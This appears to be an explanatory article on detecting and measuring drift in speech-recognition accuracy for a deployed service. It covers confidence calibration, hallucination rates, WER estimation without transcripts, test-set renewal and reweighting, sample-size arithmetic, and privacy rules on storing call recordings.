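Noise can change how speech sounds without making transcription much less accurate. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper's large version 3 model had a WER of 2.2% on LibriSpeech audiobooks and 2.6% on a noisy set of LibriSpeech recordings. A monitor that compared the sound of the two sets would probably have raised an alarm, even though WER differed by only 0.4 points.

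If a company adopts a spelling like "deadmau5" for its brand, every transcript that includes the name will now misspell it, even though the audio, transcripts and confidence scores all look normal. No method that relies on those three alone can detect the error.

*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a neighbouring field, the detection of synthetic voices. Its monitor flags a recording for review if it is unlike anything in the detector's training data, or if it resembles the real and the fake training voices equally well. The following results are for one detector, trained on a benchmark from 2019. The error rate is measured at the setting where the detector rejects real voices as often as it accepts fake ones.

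| Test recordings | Detector's error rate | Recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark as the training data | 1.37% | 21.0% |
| A newer benchmark, ASVspoof 5 | 17.47% | 20.3% |
| Recordings collected "in the wild" | 7.31% | 58.3% |

The share of recordings the monitor flagged was a poor guide to the detector's error rate. The error rate was almost thirteen times as high on the newer benchmark, yet the monitor flagged slightly fewer recordings. With another detector, it flagged 78% of the recordings from the benchmark used for training, where the error rate was only 3.6%. The monitor did serve its main purpose well, since in every test fewer than 1% of the deepfakes got past both it and the detector.

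### Measuring how far live speech has moved

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements differ by more than chance would explain. The dealership could calculate the average confidence of each call in a sample from last year and a sample from this month. A t-test divides the difference between the two samples' means by the amount they would typically differ by chance. If nothing had changed, the result would be above 2 or below -2 about one time in twenty.

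Suppose average confidence falls from 0.900 to 0.899, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across calls. With 1,000 calls in each sample, the t-statistic is 0.15, which is no evidence of a change. With a million calls in each, it is 4.7, which is very strong evidence of a change too small for any customer to notice. A busy service will nearly always find drift if it tests enough calls, so it has to decide how large a change matters.

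Another option is to train a small program to tell last year's utterances from this month's, then test it on utterances it hasn't seen before. If it is right only half the time, it has found no difference. If it is right 90% of the time, the two sets clearly differ, though the difference may be harmless, such as seasonal greetings.

A single measurement like confidence can miss a lot. Neural networks turn each utterance into long lists of numbers, called representations, at each of their layers. Atwany and colleagues compared two collections of speech by averaging these lists over each collection:

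D = (1/L) × Σ ‖a(l) − b(l)‖²

Here L is the number of layers, a(l) is the average representation of the first collection at layer l, and b(l) is that of the second. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two averages. If a layer's representations had only two numbers, with averages of (0.2, 0.5) for the test set and (0.5, 0.1) for live speech, the layer would contribute 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

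Prokeš and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how much the training recordings vary. A shift of 0.3 therefore counts for much more in a number that hardly varies between recordings than in one that varies widely.

Changes can cancel out in an average. If half the callers get clearer phones and the other half get noisier ones, the average representation might stay the same. *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) instead compares histograms and adds up the differences bar by bar, which could reveal one group splitting into two.

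### Invented text on unfamiliar speech

Atwany and colleagues used the distance D to study hallucination, in which a recogniser produces fluent text with no basis in the audio. In one example, the speaker says "ripped ocean jumper" and Whisper transcribes it as "Thank you."

They ran a wide range of recognisers on up to 1,000 utterances from each of about a dozen collections. A language model, GPT-4o mini, compared each output with the correct transcript and decided whether the recogniser had invented text. On a set of very poor transcripts, it agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time, so the rates below are approximate.

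| Speech | WER, Whisper large v3 | Utterances with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| US Supreme Court | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Home environments | 32.4% | 15.8% |

The further a collection was from LibriSpeech, the more invented text the recognisers produced, with a correlation of 0.91. WER also rose with distance, though slightly less consistently. This is good evidence that a large distance is a warning sign. However, each data point is a whole collection, and the change from audiobooks to courtrooms is far bigger than most services would see in a year. The study did not test whether the distance tracks small changes in one service's calls.

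The table also shows that WER can hide invented text. Court and medical speech had almost the same WER, but invented text was more than three times as common in the court recordings.

### Estimating errors from confidence scores

If a recogniser's confidence scores are accurate, a company can estimate the number of errors by adding up each word's probability of being wrong. A call with 200 words and an average confidence of 93% should contain about 200 × 0.07 = 14 wrong words. The company can also measure how often the recogniser is right at each level of confidence on transcribed calls, and apply those rates to live calls.

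Missing words have no confidence score, so an estimate based on those scores leaves them out. It would not have shown the errors that the Silero speech detector caused in whispered dictation.

The bigger problem is that confidence scores become inaccurate on unfamiliar speech. When a well-calibrated recogniser gives words 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. The expected calibration error measures how far a system falls short of this. Researchers calculate it by grouping words by confidence, finding the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct words in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighting each by the number of words in its group.

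In *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, Jia and Van hamme (2026) trained a recogniser on LibriSpeech and tested it on American speakers from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. They compared the recogniser's raw confidence scores with those of a small added network, which estimates confidence from how the chosen word pieces scored and ranked against the alternatives.

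| | LibriSpeech | Common Voice | Common Voice, added network retrained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's WER | 4.6% | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| Calibration error, raw confidence | 1.67% | 23.84% | – |
| Calibration error, added network | 0.35% | 18.62% | 2.27% |

The added network was almost perfect on familiar speech, but most of its advantage disappeared on unfamiliar speech. Suppose that 60% of the words a recogniser writes are correct, but its average confidence is 18.62 points too high, at about 79%. The company would estimate that 21% of the words were wrong when the true figure was 40%. That estimate would still be far above its usual level, so the company might notice a problem, but it would underestimate the number of errors by about half.

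This overconfidence arises partly because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 100%. If the name "Kestrio" never appeared in the training data, the network may give that spelling almost no probability. Nearly all the probability then goes to familiar words, and one of them can easily get a high score. Training rewarded high confidence on speech like LibriSpeech and did nothing to lower confidence on other kinds of speech.

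Jia and Van hamme recovered most of the lost performance by retraining the small network on 20,000 Common Voice utterances, without changing the recogniser. But retraining requires correct transcripts of the unfamiliar speech, and a company that had those could calculate the WER directly.

Confidence was better at ranking words than at estimating how many were wrong. On LibriSpeech, a randomly chosen correct word had higher raw confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. On Common Voice this fell to 79%, still well above the 50% expected by chance. Confidence can therefore help a company choose which words to check even when it estimates the number of errors badly.

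Whisper's confidence scores become unreliable only when noise is severe. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added artificial noise to 400 sentences at 29 levels. WER began to rise quickly once the noise was as powerful as the speech, but calibration stayed fairly stable until the noise was roughly three to ten times as powerful. When the noise was more than about three times as powerful as the speech, 11.1% of the word pieces Whisper wrote were wrong despite a confidence of at least 70%. That figure excludes obvious hallucinations.

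They then trained a program to find overconfident word pieces and lower their scores. It cut the calibration error from 8.6% to 3.6%, and the share of confidently wrong pieces from 11.1% to 6.6%. The program was trained on the same kind of artificial noise used in the test, so the results don't show whether it would work on a new phone or a new subject. Few calls to a dealership are this noisy, and unfamiliar names and accents seem to be a bigger problem.

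Larger confidence estimators may work better on unfamiliar speech. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) trained Whisper to estimate from the audio how likely each word of a transcript is to be correct. Their smallest version matched a strong earlier estimator on familiar speech and beat it on eight unfamiliar collections.

### Agreement between recognisers

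A company can also run a second recogniser on the same calls and count the differences, as Google did with its word difference rate. Suppose it takes at least ten word edits to turn the first transcript of a 100-word call into the second. One way to do this is to correct the first transcript's errors and then introduce the second's, so the two recognisers must have made at least ten errors between them, however unfamiliar the speech.

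Disagreement between recognisers does not also give an upper limit on errors, because two recognisers can make the same mistake, such as writing "Cloud Code" for Claude Code. New product names are especially likely to cause shared mistakes, since they are missing from every recogniser's training data.

Disagreement between recognisers does track intelligibility when the sound is poor. *CLEAR* (2026) uses it to estimate how much speech a listener could still recover from privacy-filtered audio. With three recognisers, the correlation was 0.807. Adding a fourth raised it only to 0.81 but increased processing time for a two-second clip from 0.30 to 1.34 seconds.

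Agreement between recognisers is good at finding correct transcripts. Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, accepted a transcript of a child's speech only if two versions of Whisper produced the same words and GPT-5 flagged nothing odd in them. The accepted transcripts were fully correct 97.4% of the time in Dutch dialogues and 98.0% in English ones. But only 40.5% of the Dutch utterances and 21.0% of the English ones passed. Many of the rejected transcripts were also correct, so the rejection rate greatly overstates the error rate.

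The share of transcripts that pass an automatic check might help detect a fall in accuracy. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) accepted a transcript if it matched the text a child was reading aloud. They accepted 42.0% of utterances from one collection, where the best recogniser had a word error rate of 5.54%, and 18.1% from a second, much noisier collection, where the best rate was 70.37%. At least 98.3% of the accepted transcripts in each collection were reliable. Live callers don't read from a script, though, so a company would have to check whether recognisers agree with each other instead.

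It is easier to tell which of two systems is better than to measure how accurate either one is. In *Unsupervised Testing of NLU models with Multiple Views*, Arava, Trager and colleagues compared programs at Amazon that work out what a user wants from the words of a request. They combined the outputs of programs built for other applications into a substitute for human labels. The best version of their method picked the better of two programs for 10 of 12 games applications and 10 of 12 music applications, and most of its mistakes occurred where the two performed almost equally well. One of the method's rules assumed that developers give related names to a request and its details, and the estimates were badly off for a game where this wasn't true.

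### Models trained to predict WER

A model trained on transcribed speech, where the errors are known, can also be used to predict the WER of speech without transcripts. In *Word Error Rate Estimation Without ASR Output*, Ali and Renals (2020) predicted a WER of 30.9% for a three-hour test set whose true WER was 28.5%. For individual sentences, the correlation between predicted and true WER was only 0.56. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out over three hours, so the method is more useful for a month of calls than for a single call.

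The calls also have to be about as difficult as the training data. Park, Chen and Hain (2024), in *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation*, found that their estimator did better when the WER of its training data was close to the WER of the speech it was tested on. A sudden rise in live WER moves the calls away from the range where an estimator works best.

Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, ran one of the largest tests of this approach, with over 40 recognisers. Their estimator relies on how closely a transcript matches the audio when a separate network represents both as lists of numbers, and on how much the transcript differs from that of a strong second recogniser. They trained the estimator on standard public test sets and applied it to four other collections. These are the results for NVIDIA's Canary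 and Whisper large v3.

| Speech | Canary: true WER | Canary: estimate | Whisper: true WER | Whisper: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy audiobooks | 4.1% | 6.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Medical consultations | 16.2% | 13.4% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Simulated air-traffic control | 30.4% | 35.5% | 64.7% | 73.9% |
| Accented parliamentary speech | 23.2% | 12.1% | 19.2% | 18.1% |

The estimates separate easy speech from very hard speech, but they aren't accurate enough to measure moderate drift. If a service using Canary went from transcribing medical consultations to transcribing accented speeches, its true WER would rise by 7.0 points while the estimate would fall by 1.3. The estimates also rank Canary ahead of Whisper on the accented speech, although Whisper was actually better.

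Waheed and colleagues' WER estimate for Canary on accented speech is off by 11.1 points, although they describe their estimation errors as single-digit throughout. For one weaker recogniser on the same speech, they estimated a WER of 59.3%, but the true figure was 157.0%.

Most of the useful information came from the second recogniser. In a test on unfamiliar speech and an unfamiliar recogniser, the estimator's count of word errors was off by an average of 1.07 per utterance. Removing the second recogniser raised this to 3.33, while removing the comparison of text and audio did not make the estimates worse. The method therefore mainly measures agreement between the two recognisers, and it is likely to miss errors that both make.

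Some estimators use only the audio. *ReFESS-QI* (2025) predicts the WER of speech that software has separated from other voices. Its average error was 17 percentage points, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.775 with the true WER. These predictions can sort good clips from bad ones, but they are too rough to detect a drift of a few points unless the errors average out across clips.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Read What You Hear*, use a different method that needs no training on transcription errors. They give a transcript to a speech synthesiser and calculate how probable the real audio would be if someone were speaking those words. This probability, P(x | y), is what the acoustic model supplies in a traditional recogniser. If the transcript has "taco" where the caller said "tahoe", the probability drops at that point in the recording, which also shows where the error is.

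To test it, they took Whisper's five best guesses for each utterance and chose the one that best explained the audio. WER fell from 15.02% to 11.93% on Switchboard's phone conversations, and from 2.06% to 1.91% on clean audiobooks. They also combined the transcripts of four recognisers, choosing the best-supported version wherever the transcripts differed. On clean audiobooks with added noise as powerful as the speech, the combined transcripts had a WER of 4.87%, against 6.81% for the best single recogniser.

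The method ranks transcripts but doesn't produce a WER. A rise in the average score could mean that the transcripts have become worse, or only that the synthesiser assigns a lower probability to the sound of callers' new phones. The method also can do little to distinguish "Juno" from "Juneau", since either word explains the audio equally well.

### Amazon's tests over time

Nearly all of these results compare one collection of speech with another. Amazon followed the same service over several years, although it measured language understanding and not WER. Language understanding is the step after speech recognition, in which a program works out what the user wants and picks out the details. In "play Hello by Adele", the intent is to play music, and the details, called slots, are the song and the artist. Amazon scored this step with

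semantic error rate = (intent errors + slot errors) / (slots in the correct answer + 1)

If the program mislabels "Adele" and gets the rest right, the rate is 1 / (2 + 1), or 33%.

In *Predicting temporal performance drop of deployed production spoken language understanding models* (2021), Do, Gaspers and colleagues used requests to a commercial German voice assistant in four domains: music, shopping, video and smart-home control. For each domain, they had data from 52 consecutive three-week cycles, or about three years. They trained a model on each cycle's data, then measured how much its error rate changed between test requests from that cycle and those from the next.

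They tried to predict this change without labels for the new requests, using a linear regression, which is a weighted sum of several clues:

- whether the new requests were further from the training data than the old ones, measured by the distance between average representations and by t-tests on each number in them
- how far the requests or words that the model put in the same category had moved
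- how well a small program could tell old requests from new ones
- the model's confidence in its intents and slots, for both sets of requests

The regression weights come from earlier cycles with known errors, so the method needs a long history of human labels, but not for the newest data.

The main practical question was which models Amazon could safely leave in place. The table counts a model as safe if its error rate rose by no more than one percentage point. Precision is the share of models the method called safe that were safe, and recall is the share of safe models that the method found. Picking models at random would give a precision equal to the share of all models that were safe.

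| Domain | Actual change in error rate (points) | Average error of prediction (points) | Share of models that were safe | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | −2.9 to +2.8 | 0.9 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 69.6% |
| Shopping | −6.1 to +4.1 | 1.9 | 71.2% | 81.3% | 70.3% |
| Video | −7.5 to +10.0 | 3.0 | 61.5% | 65.2% | 46.9% |
| Smart home | −4.0 to +3.3 | 1.2 | 84.6% | 81.1% | 68.2% |

Many cycles showed no loss. In every domain, more than half of the models either improved on the next cycle's requests or lost at most half a point. Some of the changes must also be due to chance, because each cycle had a different set of test requests.

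The predictions were least accurate for video, where errors changed the most and a warning would have been most useful. The method was only 3.7 points better than picking at random for video, and it was worse than random for smart-home requests.

Do and colleagues then tested the method on the decision Amazon faces, whether to replace a model, using 61 cycles of music requests. They counted a model as safe to keep if it did at most one point worse on the following cycle than a newly trained replacement. Of 60 models, 46 were safe. The method called 45 safe, and 37 of those were, a precision of 82.2%. Picking 45 at random would have been right about 34 or 35 times (76.7%), so the method added two or three correct decisions. Amazon could have skipped 45 updates, but in eight of those cases the old model would have been more than a point less accurate than its replacement.

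The advantage was larger with a stricter limit of half a point, where precision was 77.3% against 60.0% at random, but the method then found fewer than half of the safe models.

The following year, Amazon tried a simpler version on a live system. *Towards Need-Based Spoken Language Understanding Model Updates* (Do, Gaspers and colleagues, 2022) points out that a drift signal alone is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how much accuracy has fallen. The team had too few past releases to train a separate predictor for each domain, so they pooled the domains and predicted only whether the error rate would rise.

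The data covered 234 past releases of two types of model, and errors had risen in 126 of them (54%), close to what chance would produce if there were no general trend. For one type, the best predictor identified models whose errors had not risen with 75.8% precision, compared with 45.0% for random selection. It was the best of several combinations that were tried on only 100 releases, so its true advantage may be smaller. The most useful clue was the change in the model's average confidence in its slots.

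Amazon then ran two versions of the whole assistant side by side for ten days. Engineers had retrained every domain's model in the first version, but in the second they had retrained only the models for which the predictor forecast a rise in errors, leaving about half unchanged. None of the automatic error measures was significantly higher in the second version, and the graphics processors used for training cost 46.4% less.

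Do and colleagues did not include a version with no updates, because it might have given customers worse service. The test therefore shows that Amazon could skip about half of the updates over ten days without obvious harm. It can't show whether the predictor's choice of which half to skip was better than any other.

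## How can a test set be kept current at a reasonable cost?

Estimates made without human transcripts are too rough to measure a drift of a few points, so the dealership still needs people to transcribe some recent calls. *Combining X-Vectors and Bayesian Batch Active Learning* (2024) reports that one hour of speech can take more than eight hours to transcribe. *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set* (Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues, 2020) notes that when companies pay for labelling, they often spend the money on training data without updating the test set.

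### Four renewal policies

Suppose the dealership has a test set of 1,000 transcribed utterances.

A team could replace all of its test recordings every month. The developers of the recogniser Fun-ASR made a new test set once, because they worried that old public ones had leaked into training data. They used videos posted online after 30 June and had people transcribe them (*Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025)). Lebryk and colleagues recommend separating test recordings from training recordings by date or speaker rather than at random. In one widely used version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training recordings, although the recognisers copied no more transcript mistakes for those speakers than for the others.

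A cheaper policy is to add 100 new utterances a month and remove the 100 oldest. Each recording leaves the test set after ten months, and the company can then use it for training. But the measured WER changes slowly. If a new phone line raises live WER by five points over a weekend, only a tenth of the test set reflects the change a month later, so the measured WER rises by about half a point.

The dealership could also keep its old recordings and give more weight to the types of call that have become more common. Or it could sample each product, device or customer separately, so that small groups get enough recordings.

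| Policy | New transcripts a month | Speech the score reflects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole set | 1,000 | This month's | Cost |
| Add and remove some | 100 | The last ten months' | Slow to show sudden changes |
| Reweight old recordings | 0 | Old recordings in this month's proportions | Misses new kinds of speech |
| Sample each group separately | As many as the groups need | This month's, with a WER for each group | Requires knowing each call's group |

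A company can combine these policies, for example by reweighting every month and adding recordings only where the old ones are too few.

### Reweighting old recordings

Taskazan and colleagues tested how much a company can do with an outdated test set and plenty of unlabelled live data. They used bank records, credit records and clothing images, not speech.

The first part of the method applies the model's test accuracy in each confidence bin to live items, which a program sorts into the same bins. Suppose the model is right on 95% of test items in a high-confidence bin and 60% in a lower one. If 70% of live items fall in the first bin and 30% in the second, the estimated live accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%.

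The second part corrects the mix. K-means clustering, which sorts items into K groups by similarity, groups the test and live items together. Each test item then gets the weight

w = (|T| / |P|) / (t / p)

where |T| and |P| are the total numbers of test and live items, and t and p are the numbers of each in that item's cluster. This equals the cluster's share of the live data divided by its share of the test data. The program drops test items with very low weights and duplicates the others roughly in proportion to their weights.

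For example, suppose the dealership has 1,000 test utterances and 10,000 live ones, all of equal length, in two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Test utterances | 800 | 200 |
| Live utterances | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Weight | 0.1 / 0.16 = 0.625 | 0.1 / 0.04 = 2.5 |
| WER | 8% | 20% |

Without weights, the test WER is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 20% = 10.4%. With them, it is

(800 × 0.625 × 8% + 200 × 2.5 × 20%) / 1,000 = 14.0%

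The dealership can make this correction without transcribing more recordings, but the estimate loses some precision because half of it now depends on only 200 recordings. If errors vary equally within both groups, the weighted set is about as precise as a random sample of 640 utterances (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights).

Taskazan and colleagues tested the method on artificial drift. They split each dataset in two by some feature, such as whether the bank had contacted a customer by mobile phone. If the training and test sets had 10% of one kind and 90% of the other, the live set had the reverse. They tried eight proportions, from 10–90 to 90–10.

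They then revealed the labels of new live items in 40 small batches. In some runs they only added these items to the test set, and in others they also removed an equal number of old ones. They chose the items either at random or by how uncertain the confidence bins were. They tested these four update strategies with eight proportions on two splits of the bank data and one split of each other dataset, for a total of 128 experiments.

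The table shows the error in estimated accuracy, summed over the whole labelling process. A moderate mismatch means proportions of 30–70 or 40–60, and an extreme one means 10–90 or 20–80.

| Method | Moderate mismatch | Extreme mismatch | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test score | 101.1 | 283.2 | 192.2 |
| Reweighted test score | 62.3 | 150.1 | 106.2 |
| Confidence bins | 48.5 | 159.4 | 104.0 |
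| Confidence bins and reweighting | 50.1 | 123.3 | 86.7 |

Reweighting alone removed almost half of the error. Removing old items also helped. Methods that did this had an average error of 110 to 111, compared with 132 to 136 for methods that didn't. When old items were removed, choosing which items to add by uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random, which is simpler.

The paper's main result is that a company can cut labelling by 80–100% if it accepts an error of about six percentage points in its accuracy estimate. On the bank and credit data, the reduction was 100% because the confidence bins already gave an estimate within that error before anyone labelled a new item. On the clothing images, it was 80%. The paper's conclusion gives the tolerance as 5%, but its detailed results give these reductions at 6%. A speech team that wants to notice a one-point rise in WER needs a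 much more precise estimate, so its reduction would probably be smaller.

The method also assumes that only the proportions of each kind of item have changed, and that the model is as accurate on each kind as before. The experiments largely guaranteed this by mixing the same two kinds of data in different amounts. But in speech, a new codec can raise the WER on every kind of call. Confidence scores also become too high on unfamiliar speech, which would make the accuracy estimated from the bins too high. Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on a live recogniser, so the 80–100% figure is a reason to try the method on speech, but the savings there could be different.

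### New products need new recordings

Suppose the dealership's 10,000 live utterances now include 2,000 about the new Kestrio, with a WER of 30%, and 4,000 each from groups A and B. True live WER is

0.4 × 8% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 17.2%

The test set has no Kestrio calls, so t is zero and the formula for the weight divides by zero. Choosing a large weight by hand doesn't help, because there are no recordings to apply it to. Reweighting groups A and B gives 14.0% again, and any weighted average of the two must be between 8% and 20%, even if every caller starts asking about the Kestrio.

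Clustering can make the estimate worse. If the program puts the Kestrio calls in group A because they sound like ordinary service calls, A appears to make up 60% of live speech. The estimate is then 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 20% = 12.8%, so it falls when the true WER rises.

But if the Kestrio calls form their own cluster, the dealership can see that it has 2,000 live utterances of a kind that the test set lacks. It can transcribe 100 of them, estimate their WER and include it with a weight of 20%. The main advantage of sampling by group is that the dealership can transcribe more calls on a rare subject than a random sample would contain. If a subject makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample of 1,000 calls would include only about 20 on it, too few to measure its WER. The dealership can transcribe 200 instead and still give them a weight of 2%.

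Sampling by group can also make the overall estimate more precise. The variance of the combined estimate is the sum of W² × V over all groups, where W is a group's share of live speech and V is the variance of its estimated error rate, as in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016). The most efficient plan, Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its share times its within-group standard deviation.

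*AB/BA analysis* (2022) applies this to programs that detect a spoken keyword. In its example, two programs disagree on 10% of recordings and agree on the rest. The expected rate of false alarms is 20% where they disagree and 5% where they agree. Neyman allocation assigns 17% of the labels to the disagreements. By the paper's formula, this reduces the variance by only about 8% compared with a random sample.

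Sampling by group can also make estimates less accurate. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) compared sampling plans for estimating the quality of English–German translations. The average error was 0.171 with random sampling, 0.158 when each document got its proportional share, and 0.213 with the supposedly optimal allocation. Optimal allocation depends on knowing how much scores vary within each group, and poor guesses may explain its larger error. In any single draw, proportional sampling was only slightly more likely than random sampling to give the better estimate. A speech team should therefore sample by group mainly to measure the groups, and not count on extra precision.

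Some tools instead select recordings to find as many errors as possible. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritizing Speech Test Cases*, trained a program to predict from a text which words a recogniser will get wrong. With the same amount of audio, the texts it ranked highest exposed 12.63% more wrong words than those chosen by the next-best method. This is useful for finding faults and collecting training data, but a test set chosen this way would greatly overstate live WER because it leaves out most of the easy speech.

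### How many speakers a one-point change requires

Even random samples differ slightly in WER. Engineers often estimate this sampling error with a bootstrap. A program draws utterances at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original. It calculates the WER of this new set, then repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

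This assumes that utterances are independent, but those from one speaker share an accent, a microphone and often a subject. If the recogniser makes many errors on one sentence from a caller, it will probably make many on the next. Differences between speakers can be very large. In six datasets covered by *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation* (2022), the gap between the best and worst results for held-out speakers ranged from 13 points in Iban to 55 points in Fongbe.

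Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, proposed resampling whole blocks of related utterances, such as everything one person said, rather than individual utterances. They tested the method on simulated errors from two recognisers with true WERs of 10.0% and 9.5%, using 3,000 utterances in blocks of 30. With a correlation of 0.2 between utterances in a block, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true difference only 54.4% of the time. The blockwise interval was about two and a half times as wide and contained it 94.7% of the time.

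The effect is just as clear on real speech. Liu and Peng (2022), in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, measured a WER of 10.10% on LibriSpeech's harder test set, about five hours of audio from 33 readers. The confidence interval was 9.66% to 10.53% when they resampled single utterances, but 8.40% to 12.20% when they resampled whole speakers. They consider the second interval somewhat too wide, because a speaker's sentences on different subjects may be nearly independent. Their compromise between the two methods gave 8.79% to 11.65%.

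These figures show how much speech a company needs to detect a one-point change in live WER. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error by speaker is 3.80 / 3.92 = 0.97 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change between two separate samples, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the change must be at least

2.8 × √2 × standard error

Detecting a one-point change therefore requires a standard error of about 0.25 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of speakers, so each sample must be about (0.97 / 0.25)² = 15 times as large as LibriSpeech's. That means 75 hours of speech from about 500 people in each period, which would take 600 hours to type at eight hours per hour of speech. The calculation based on single utterances would have given about four hours of speech.

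Real callers may differ more from one another than audiobook readers do. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard deviation of 15 points between speakers, almost three times what the LibriSpeech interval implies. By its formula, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups takes about 35 speakers in each. Detecting a one-point difference takes a hundred times as many, about 3,500 in each.

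Herron and colleagues also show that extra recordings from the same people help only a little, because they reduce the uncertainty about each speaker but not the uncertainty caused by differences between speakers. The dealership should therefore transcribe a minute from each of many callers rather than whole calls from a few. Most companies can't afford to transcribe thousands of callers every month, but they can still detect large changes quickly and pool several months of data to look for small ones.

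Machine estimates can stretch the budget further if a company corrects them with a random human-transcribed sample. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (2026) uses this approach, called prediction-powered inference, to estimate how often people say particular words. Applied to utterances of equal length, the same arithmetic is

corrected WER = average predicted WER of all live calls + average of (true WER − predicted WER) on the transcribed sample

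If a program predicts an average error rate of 9% across all live calls, and its predictions for 500 randomly chosen utterances are on average four points too low, the corrected estimate is 13%. The correction removes the program's overall bias, even when the speech is unfamiliar. It greatly reduces the number of transcripts needed only if the program's predictions also separate calls with high error rates from those with low ones. The sentence-level correlation of 0.56 that Ali and Renals reported would reduce that number by about 30% at best.

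### Keeping a fixed set beside the rolling one

Comparing two recognisers takes much less speech if both transcribe the same recordings. A mumbling caller raises both error rates, so most of that caller's effect disappears when engineers subtract one from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for language-model tests:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

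The covariance is large when both systems tend to make more errors on the same items. In Liu and Peng's LibriSpeech test, the speaker-based interval was 3.8 points wide for one recogniser's WER but 1.2 points for the difference between two recognisers. The test's five hours of speech were therefore enough to detect a one-point difference between the recognisers, while detecting a one-point change in live speech would take 75 hours of speech from each period.

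A company can find out why its rolling score has changed by running the old recogniser on the new calls. Suppose last year's recogniser had a WER of 10% on last year's calls, and this year's has 11% on this year's. If the old recogniser gets 13% on this year's calls, the speech became harder by three points and the update recovered two. Without that third figure, the update would seem to have made things worse. The reference transcripts must not start from either recogniser's output, because typists correcting it may leave its mistakes in place.

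Comparisons over many years need recordings that stay the same. *Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight unchanged datasets of English accents. None of the recognisers' developers had used these datasets in their own published tests. For each dataset, the paper measured the gap between a standard accent (mainstream American or southern British) and the accent with the highest average WER.

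The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English in one dataset, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English in another. The gap shrank significantly over the four years in only two of the eight datasets. In one of those two, it then started to grow again, and the newest recogniser's gap of 9.2 points equalled the average for the whole period.

Accuracy on some accents also fell sharply between releases. On one set of sentences read by people whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda, Meta's MMS had a WER 65 points higher than the Whisper model before it in the sequence. The two systems come from different companies, and Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, so the drop doesn't show that a single product got worse. But both models transcribed the same recordings, so new speakers or harder sentences can't explain it. Testing each model on a fresh sample from its own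 year would have left those explanations open.

A small fixed set is cheap for a company to keep because people transcribe it only once. But it can't measure how well any of these systems handles today's callers, and keeping it private doesn't fully stop developers from tuning their systems to it. Hugging Face asked the two suppliers of its leaderboard's private recordings not to share the recordings with their clients, but it acknowledges that a recogniser could still gain an advantage from training on similar data from the same suppliers.

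### Limits on storing live recordings

A rolling test set requires the company to store customers' calls and usually to let people listen to them. Europe's board of data protection authorities, the EDPB, addressed this in its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants. Some services kept recordings until users asked to have them deleted, and the board considers this incompatible with the rule that companies keep personal data no longer than necessary. If reviewers find an accidental recording, the company must check whether it has a legal basis for using it.

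According to Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on virtual voice assistants*, the board also treats carrying out a command and improving the assistant as separate purposes, and counts human review as part of improvement. The contract with the user covers carrying out commands, but other uses generally need consent, so a company that transcribes calls for testing would probably need it too. Requiring consent can bias the sample, because people who agree may speak differently from those who refuse, and collecting more calls from people who agree doesn't correct that.

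American courts have reached different results under different laws. In one case, a customer named Taylor phoned Domino's and spoke to an AI system from ConverseNow, believing it was an employee. Taylor complained, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that ConverseNow could use callers' speech to improve its own products. In August 2025 the court let claims under California's wiretap law proceed, partly for that reason (Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025)). It did not decide whether ConverseNow had broken the law.

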